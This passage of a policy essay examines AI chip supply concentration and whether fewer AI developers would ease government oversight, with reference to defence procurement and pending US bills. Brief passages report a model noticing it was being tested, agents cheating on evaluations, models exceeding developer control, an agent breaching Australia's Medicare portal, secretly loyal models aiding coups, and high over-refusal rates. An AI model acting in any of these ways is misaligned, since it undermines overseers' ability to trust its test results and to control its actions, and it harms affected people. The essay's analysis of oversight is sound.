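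The arrangement has produced little trade. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October, then stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). The company did not explain why, but Beijing had restricted imports to make China less dependent on American technology. If the 25% applied to all of these sales, the US government received about $600 million. The sales were only 2% of Nvidia's revenue, so Washington can no longer put much pressure on the company by threatening to withhold licences for China.

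Meanwhile, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by renting chips in other countries' data centres (CBS News, 2026, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*). According to Johnson (2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), the rule also requires licences for five more countries.

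### The stake in Intel

Intel is the only American company trying to match TSMC in making advanced chips. The Biden administration promised Intel up to $11 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip plants. Intel had received $2.2 billion when the Trump administration froze the remaining payments in March 2025. That August, the administration released $8.9 billion in exchange for about 10% of the company. The shares were worth close to $25 billion in late November 2026, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

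Intel apparently had little choice but to accept the deal. According to board papers from a shareholder's lawsuit over it, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's lawyers, who want the court to dismiss the case, reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms.

In the 1990s the Pentagon paid companies that had merged. The CHIPS Act money for Intel could have the opposite effect, because it helps to keep a possible competitor to TSMC in business. Other CHIPS Act grants have gone to TSMC and Samsung for plants in the United States, including one in Arizona where TSMC has made advanced chips since late 2024. Those grants protect the chip supply against a war or an earthquake in Taiwan, but they don't add a supplier.

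The stake also gives the government a reason to favour Intel over newer companies. Every $1 move in Intel's share price changes the value of the government's holding by about $433 million. Primack (2026) reports in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that the board papers mention ways the administration could help Intel, "including with customers".

Trump has talked about taking a stake in Nvidia too, and senior officials have said people should take the idea seriously, but there was no deal by early December 2026. A stake would give the government a much larger financial interest in the company than its share of H200 sales to China did. Nvidia was worth about $5.8 trillion at its peak in October and has since lost more than $2 trillion, so a 10% stake would be worth up to about $380 billion. The government's share of the H200 sales in the last quarter was at most one six-hundredth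 of that.

### The antitrust inquiries

The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration but has not sued. The inquiry covers the company's acquisitions, its investments in other firms and whether it pressured buyers. France is also investigating Nvidia.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models, for $12.9 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Officials want to know whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt its rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The purchase would not change the HHI for accelerators, but it raises the same worry as Lockheed Martin's purchase of Loral, which supplied parts to Lockheed Martin's competitors.

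The other deal removed a possible competitor, Groq, which designed its own AI chips. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire its top executives. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI had a similar structure. Nvidia has also discussed buying Reflection AI, one of the newer companies that the Pentagon chose for its classified networks. Regulators are therefore mostly looking at how Nvidia might extend its position, and blocking these deals would not create another large supplier of accelerators.

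### Paying for a second source

When the Pentagon has only one supplier of something important, it sometimes pays for a second. *Back to the Future* (Letts, McGinn and Beutel) describes several ways to do this. Officials can divide an order between two companies, or have the original maker teach another company to build the same product. Either way, the government pays for two sets of tools and sometimes two designs, and each company makes fewer units, which tends to raise the cost of each unit. The government saves money only if competition lowers prices by more than these added costs.

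The best-known success involved fighter engines. In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney was the only engine supplier for the F-15 and F-16. Its F100 engine tended to stall, and Air Force officials thought the company was slow to fix it, so the Air Force paid General Electric to develop an alternative, the F110, based on an engine for the B-1 bomber. The two companies then competed every year from 1984 to 1994, in what the Congressional Research Service (2006) calls the Great Engine War.

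In the first split, for fiscal year 1985, the Air Force bought General Electric's engine for the F-16 and Pratt & Whitney's for the F-15. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that the two offers were comparable for the whole order, but that General Electric's was better for a divided one. Air Force figures for the first four years showed savings of about a fifth over the engines' lifetimes. This is good evidence that the competition helped, but the savings are relative to the programme's original estimate, which may have been too high.

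The Pentagon tried again with the F-35, and Congress had provided about $2.5 billion for a second engine by the time the Congressional Research Service published *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine*. GAO's 2010 testimony *Joint Strike Fighter* estimated that continuing the competition would cost another $4.5 billion to $5.7 billion, and that the government would recover this if competition saved 10.1% to 12.6%. The calculation is:

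saving needed to break even = extra cost of the second source ÷ total spending on the product

GAO's figures imply total spending of about $45 billion. If there were half as many engines and the extra cost stayed the same, the saving needed would double to between 20% and 25%, so even a saving as large as the F-16's might not have been enough.

GAO thought the F-35 engine competition would probably pay for itself, but two other reviews, one of them by the Pentagon's own cost analysts, disagreed (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *It's Still a Question of Short-term Economics*). The Pentagon cancelled the second engine in 2011, calling the initial costs unaffordable. The government had already paid for most of the development, but the competition never took place. GAO's later *Joint Strike Fighter* report described the long-term business case as an unanswered question.

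Results for missiles are mixed too. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (Lyon, 2000) found that a second source lowered the unit cost of the average complex missile by the seventh year, but produced no apparent savings for simple ones. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* concluded that the government had lost money on all four missile programmes it examined. *Competition in Defense Acquisition* argues that early reports of large savings relied on weak methods and that better studies found added costs.

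These comparisons can be unfair to second sources, because the Pentagon tended to add one after the original supplier had quality problems. *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?* (Lyon, 2006) corrected for this and found that second sources did reduce costs. That result deserves more weight than a simple count of four programmes. But a company that expects to share production with a rival may invest less in the original design, and in the theoretical model in *Second Sourcing* (Riordan and Sappington, 1989), the government is often better off with one supplier.

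### What a second source for accelerators would take

Buyers of AI chips have a much stronger reason to pay for a second supplier than the Pentagon had. Nvidia's data-centre sales are running at about $430 billion a year, so a 1% price cut would save its customers $4.3 billion annually, nearly as much as GAO's lower estimate of the cost of continuing the whole F-35 engine competition.

Some customers are already doing this. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and Anthropic uses both companies' chips as well as Nvidia's. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy large numbers of AMD's chips in a deal that could also give it a stake in AMD. Like the two fighter engines, these chips have different designs but do the same job, so governments have little need to pay for another design.

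Governments could do more about software. The Air Force could switch engines because it had aircraft that could take either of two engines. A government could similarly require that the AI software it pays for run on at least two companies' chips. This would help only a little, since most of the world's AI software is private.

Teaching another company to make Nvidia's current chip would be much less useful. The complex missiles in Lyon's study didn't become cheaper until the seventh year, while Nvidia introduces a new generation of accelerators about once a year. The method worked better when chips changed more slowly. In the early 1980s IBM insisted on a second manufacturer for the Intel processor in its personal computers, and AMD got the licence. IBM could insist because Intel badly wanted the order, but no government is that important a customer for Nvidia.

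A second source is most needed in fabrication, because TSMC makes AMD's and Google's accelerators as well as Nvidia's. To provide one, Samsung or Intel would have to produce leading accelerators in large numbers at similar quality. This would probably take tens of billions of dollars, and chip designers would have to adapt their designs to another company's process. Someone would also have to place large orders while the new source was still worse than TSMC. The government's Intel deal supplies some of the money but does not guarantee the orders. Establishing a second maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines would be even harder and would probably take a decade or more.

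### Whether a narrow supply chain is easier to control

Some researchers see an advantage in having so few suppliers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are an unusually good place to regulate AI, because officials can count and withhold physical objects, whereas anyone can copy software. Nearly all leading AI chips come from TSMC, so a government with influence over TSMC and its suppliers can limit who gets the chips and estimate who has enough to train a frontier model.

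This is a good argument, and export controls would be much harder to enforce if 50 companies in 20 countries made accelerators. But counting chips has proved difficult even with one seller. Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the previous quarter, which would be only about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Nvidia may have recorded other sales at a different time, and the Commerce Department may have better figures, but the public numbers do not match. Counting also does not show who is using a chip in a rented data centre, which is why the department needed its November rule.

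The argument also does not depend on Nvidia staying dominant. AMD, Google and Amazon are American companies that depend on TSMC too, so the United States could have several strong accelerator designers and still control exports. A second manufacturer would weaken that control only slightly if it were in the United States or an allied country.

A more serious objection is that a government may not want to restrain a supplier that it earns money from or relies on. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspected of smuggling Nvidia's chips into China, illustrates this. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents on the case in August 2025, saying that Kessler had given permission. The agents declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case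 by the book. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case.

The transfer of the Commerce Department's Megaspeed inquiry to the Justice Department is weak evidence that Nvidia received special treatment. Prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand back from a criminal inquiry, and the Commerce Department says it acted properly. Most of the account comes from unnamed officials, and there were no public charges by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The government's 25% share of H200 sales also did not stop the Commerce Department from tightening its export rules in November.

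The defence record partly supports the objection. Raytheon's 2024 settlements covered violations of arms-export rules as well as false cost data, but the government kept buying from the company because it needed the Patriot missile system. In February 1995, while the mergers were under way, President Clinton adopted an arms-export policy that required officials to consider the effect of each sale on American defence companies. Because the government needed its suppliers to survive, it had a reason to approve their exports.

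Neither case shows that consolidation made the government more lenient. Raytheon made the Patriot before the mergers, and governments with many arms makers also promote arms exports. The Pentagon opposed Lockheed Martin's bid for Northrop Grumman even though it depended on both companies. But it did not own shares in either, so the defence mergers do not show how strictly a government would regulate Nvidia if it owned shares in the company and stood to lose billions of dollars whenever their price fell.

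## Whether a few AI developers would be easier to oversee

Having few suppliers makes AI chips easier to track, and some people expect a similar benefit from having few AI developers. A government could probably inspect two or three companies, or one national project, more thoroughly than a dozen. But it would also have to act on what its inspectors found, which is difficult when its own agencies rely on the company. The defence record is useful for understanding how a government can discipline a supplier it needs, though it is of little help in deciding how to test an AI model.

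### The case for fewer developers

Few people can carry out safety evaluations, which test an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or inspect its developer for dangerous practices. A government with 60 evaluators could send 20 to each of three developers but only five to each of twelve. Evaluators also have to learn each developer's training methods, security and records. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that with only about five frontier labs, government evaluations could be faster and more independent than those done by a new industry of private assessors.

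Fewer developers would also mean fewer places to guard. A thief can get a frontier model by copying the weights, the numbers that training produces, from any one company. If five developers each faced an independent 10% risk of theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With one developer, it would be 10%, if the risk to that developer stayed the same.

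Competition may also lead developers to take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's care. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to do so itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

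If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader will take this much care, up to the maximum of 1:

care = (leader's capability − runner-up's capability) ÷ enmity

If the leader took any more care, the runner-up would prefer to reduce its own care and overtake. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink the leader's advantage. The following table gives the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1.

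| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 4 | 80% | 61% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes, for example, that a team taking full care can never cause a disaster, which is why the risk from a single team is zero. But risk in the model depends on the teams' hostility as well as their number. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face about the same risk as two with an enmity of 1, so an agreement that made losing the race less bad for the losers might bring much of the safety benefit of merging.

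A single developer could also pause more easily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Other companies' work and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continue during the delay. Competitors might also break antitrust law by agreeing to pause together, but a single developer would not need such an agreement.

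The best precedent for this view may be the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. One office has run it since the late 1940s, overseeing everything from reactor design to operator training, and its director serves for eight years. It buys its reactors from one manufacturer, BWX Technologies. The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. So a government can manage a dangerous technology safely with a single supplier. But the office employs engineers who know the reactors about as well as the manufacturer does, and no government has comparable expertise in frontier AI.

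### Proposals for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of developing the most powerful AI by about 2027 or 2028. He thought start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a technology with such military importance needed a government chain of command. He also argued that a project with a comfortable lead over China could use some of that lead to work on safety. He thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not expect the government to nationalise the companies outright.

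Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed an international version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Member countries would jointly run one highly secure laboratory and ban all other development of advanced AI. This would do more to stop racing than a national project would, but inspectors would still have to check that companies and governments around the world were obeying the ban.

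Some people want a national project for reasons other than safety. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project so that the United States would reach human-level AI before China. It suggested long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. That could speed up the race without reducing the number of developers.

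In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson were unsure how centralising would affect racing and security. A single project would end competition between Western companies but might intensify the race with China. It could receive more help from the security services but would also be a more attractive target. They tentatively concluded that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

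Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang took a similar view of the race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that China would notice a crash programme and might respond by sabotaging it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model gives a 61% chance of disaster if three American developers and one Chinese developer compete with an enmity of 0.5. If the Americans combined, only two teams would remain, but the risk would rise to 67% if China then came to regard an American success as a catastrophe. The merger would reduce the risk only if it gave the Americans a bigger lead or did not alarm China so much.

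The claim about security is doubtful too. Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs, was an isolated and guarded site, but Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Governments can also help several companies improve their security without merging them.

A government can also slow development without choosing a single developer. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest domestic rules on when companies may develop AI above a given level of capability, which the United States could later extend through international agreements. They argue that this would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced. The week before the paper was published, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers had signed an open letter asking the government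 to support an international effort of this kind.

### What the government would lose

If a government relied on one developer, it would be reluctant to stop that developer's work. Suppose four companies each do a quarter of an agency's AI work. If one company's model turns out to be dangerous, the agency can switch it off and move the work to the other three. If one company did all the work, the agency would have to stop all of it. Both the company and the officials would know this when the officials decided how seriously to take a worrying test result.

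A government overseeing fewer developers would also have fewer rival experts to check each company's models. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Each company had the skills to find faults in the other's models and little reason to hide them. The exercise was voluntary, but a government with only one developer could not request a similar one because there would be no rival to run the tests.

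Employees are another check that works better with several companies. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 from OpenAI signed an open letter during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. They urged their leaders not to let the companies' models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. Signing such a letter is easier for employees when another company would hire them. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI.

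The most serious objection is about political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone trying to seize power illegally has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI might do their jobs without refusing. The danger is greatest when a few people control the best systems, or when someone can secretly train a model to be loyal to them. If there were several developers, outsiders could use comparable models to look for such tampering or resist its effects.

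A government project would not necessarily be better supervised than a company. From the 1950s, contractors at the government-owned Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy needed the parts and was also responsible for the plant's safety. In June 1989 the FBI raided the plant to investigate environmental crimes, and in 1992 the plant's former operator, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Congress had created a separate board in 1988 to oversee safety at US nuclear weapons plants. A national AI project would need something similar, and secrecy would make that harder.

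The money saved by needing fewer evaluators is small compared to these problems. If each evaluator costs $300,000 a year, a team of 20 for one more developer costs $6 million a year, or about 0.01% of OpenAI's annual revenue. Governments may struggle to hire enough evaluators, but training more would be a better response than removing a developer.

### Why testing a model differs from auditing a bill

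The Pentagon's auditors compare a company's records to rules that both sides have accepted, so they can usually work out the correct figure. Safety evaluators have no such figure to work out, because they have to predict how a system that nobody fully understands will behave in untested situations.

A model that passes every test can still misbehave many times a day if it is widely used. If it passes 1,000 independent tests without misbehaving, evaluators can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in no more than about 0.3% of similar situations (3 ÷ 1,000). If people use it a million times a day, it could still misbehave as many as about 3,000 times a day.

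The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked that it might be in a test. Although a defence contractor can hide documents from an auditor, its missiles do not perform better because an inspector is watching.

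The standards are still unfinished. NIST, the US government's standards agency, runs the country's main centre for testing AI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre's researchers have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what people could do without it. According to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

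An evaluator therefore cannot directly copy the Pentagon's methods. But a government has to give both auditors and evaluators access, hire enough of them, and be able to punish companies that mislead them. The Pentagon did badly on all three. It failed to secure technical data for the F-35, halved its acquisition workforce, and had to ask TransDigm for voluntary refunds.

### The three bills in Congress

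In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
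| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |
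| Power to stop a model | Government can block dangerous models | Government can refuse approval | Commerce secretary can block release or order an emergency halt |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised that version, which would have overridden new state laws on auditing and incident reports. Trahan has since dropped that provision, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy, but is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors released the text on 2 December, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later (Targeted News Service carried both announcements). The current Congress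 ends in early January 2027, so unless it acts very quickly, the sponsors will have to start again in the next one.

### Who gets inside

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the Pentagon's system of resident inspectors, who work at the largest contractors' plants. An inspector who is there every day can notice that a company has skipped a test or that staff are worried about a model. An outside organisation that receives a finished model for a few weeks would probably miss both.

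Access before internal use is especially important because a developer can use a new model in its own research long before selling it. If the model might escape human control, an evaluation just before public release could come too late. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISSI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Evaluators could hardly enforce such limits without seeing the training itself.

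Outside organisations can specialise, they can pay more than the civil service, and a president cannot easily order them to change a result. Schiff favoured a mixture of the two approaches before introducing his bill. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called truly independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

The Pentagon had people at Lockheed Martin's plants and still lacked the F-35 data it needed, so putting evaluators inside an AI developer would not be enough on its own. They would also need a legal right to see training records, internal test results and incident reports.

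### Who pays and trains the evaluators

Government evaluators would be public employees, so Congress would have to fund them or charge the developers a fee. Independent organisations could also take money directly from the companies they evaluate. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would allow this, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's reporting.

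That condition is too weak, because an evaluator whose fee is guaranteed still wants the developer to hire it again next year. The problem gets worse with fewer developers, since an evaluator with ten equal clients loses 10% of its income if one leaves, while an evaluator with two loses half. A handful of developers would have buyer power over their evaluators, much as the Pentagon has over companies that make only weapons.

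There is good experimental evidence on this from pollution auditing. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

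The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Rechecking would also be less effective for AI, because a model's safety is far harder to recheck than pollution. That makes it more important to remove an evaluator's reasons to be lenient. Congress could charge every developer a fee and let the regulator assign the evaluators.

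Training evaluators independently of the companies is harder, because most people with experience of frontier models have worked for a developer. Evaluators may also hope to work for one later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at American nuclear plants, limits each posting to seven years so that inspectors do not grow too close to the operator. A regulator could also rotate AI evaluators, but with only two or three developers, there would be few places to send them and few other employers for them to join afterwards.

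Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of a regulator relying on a company's own experts. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft because they knew it better than the agency's staff did. After two crashes, a House committee concluded in September 2020 that this arrangement had created conflicts of interest and that some of these employees had failed to pass concerns on to the agency.

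### What punishment would be credible

A halt order is the most powerful sanction in the bills, but also the hardest to use against a company the government relies on. A fine is more credible because it does not interrupt supply, so the government could punish Raytheon while still relying on its Patriot missiles.

The SAFE AI Act would also provide for civil penalties, along with emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The penalties would need to be large, since Raytheon's total bill of more than $950 million would be about 2% of OpenAI's annual revenue.

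The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Government dependence on a developer may weaken this sanction least, because victims could sue even if officials held back for fear of losing access to its models. Private lawsuits play a similar role in defence, where a former employee's suit formed part of the Raytheon settlement.

A threat to refuse approval under the MONITOR Act can be credible because government agencies can normally keep using a developer's current model if the next one is blocked. They lose an improvement rather than a service they depend on. The threat is less credible in a close military race, where officials may think waiting is too risky, and refusing approval does nothing if the dangerous model is already in use.

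Anthropic's draft would set a much higher bar for intervention. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals sensible policies that the company had advocated since June. A clear threshold protects companies from arbitrary decisions, which Anthropic has had particular reason to fear since its dispute with the Pentagon. But evaluators will rarely be able to show that a harm is imminent, because their tests are so uncertain.

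The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timing. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, which Hashim and his co-authors call a very long wait given the pace of AI progress. The government could also become more dependent on the companies in that time.

### What officials can see today

Without such a law, the US government relies on requests and its general powers. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes an order of 2 June that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. While officials were still discussing such reviews, Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The administration has since gone further. Hashim and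 colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect put the administration's current practice into law, and that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. A review before release would not have revealed the breach, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026) that the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

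This case supports mandatory incident reports and resident evaluators more than it supports having fewer developers. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's incident records might have known about the breach months earlier. Reducing the number of companies would have made no difference, because the problem was that OpenAI knew about the breach and the government did not. An American evaluator might not have helped Australia unless the law required the US government to warn the foreign governments affected. Australia has little leverage over frontier developers because it is a small customer and has no frontier developer of its own.

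The FTC has also subpoenaed documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents" (October 2026). It reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe" (October 2026).

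The FTC's demands are a better model for AI oversight than the Pentagon's audits, because the demands do not depend on government contracts. But the agency is using a power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, so it can more easily investigate whether a company misled its customers than whether a model is safe. It is also investigating incidents after they happened.

The investigation of Anthropic may look political, since the administration was already fighting the company in court. The FTC's demands to OpenAI are evidence against a political motive, though they do not rule it out. With only one developer, it would be harder to tell a fair investigation from a vendetta, because nobody could check whether the agency treated a competitor the same way.

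### Who does the testing

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the operating budget of the American testing centre at $15 million. OpenAI takes in that much in less than three hours. At $300,000 a person, the budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing power. By comparison, the Pentagon's contract audit agency has about 4,000 employees.

When a House committee considered a bill that would give the centre extra work, Obernolte proposed raising the centre's funding to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the amendment. The SAFE AI Act would need much more than the centre's current budget, because placing 20 evaluators in each of five companies would cost about $30 million a year in staff alone.

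Britain has taken this more seriously. In 2023 it set aside £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which reported having more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Britain has more of the expertise needed for oversight, but it has less power over the American companies it tests.

Even with enough money, the American centre might not be independent. In June, the Office of Sen. Ted Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's mandate also includes opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. An official who has to promote an industry abroad may be slow to announce that one of its products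 is dangerous.

This conflict would be worse with a national champion or a single project, since bad test results would embarrass the government as well as the company. With several developers, a critical report on one need not reflect badly on American AI as a whole.

### Lobbying

The defence primes have long worked to influence the officials who buy from them, and AI companies are starting to do the same. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine AI companies with links to recent Pentagon awards. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Campaign contributions from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy also rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024.

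These sums are still modest. The Bulletin contrasts the AI companies' millions with hundreds of millions for the five big primes, though the figure for the primes probably covers several years. Some of the increase also comes from Anthropic and xAI, which did not exist ten years ago. However, the comparison understates the AI companies' political spending, because they depend much less on defence and do most of that spending elsewhere. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

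AI companies also gain influence when their executives advise the government. In 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as officers to advise it on modernisation, including Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI. This gives the Army expertise it badly needs, but makes it harder to separate the Army's advisers from its suppliers' employees.

For now, the developers disagree about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards and opposes Leading the Future. Legislators can therefore hear one company's experts dispute another's claims about what regulation would cost. If the leading developers merged, they would probably lobby for the same rules, and Congress would have to find people outside the industry who knew enough to contradict them.
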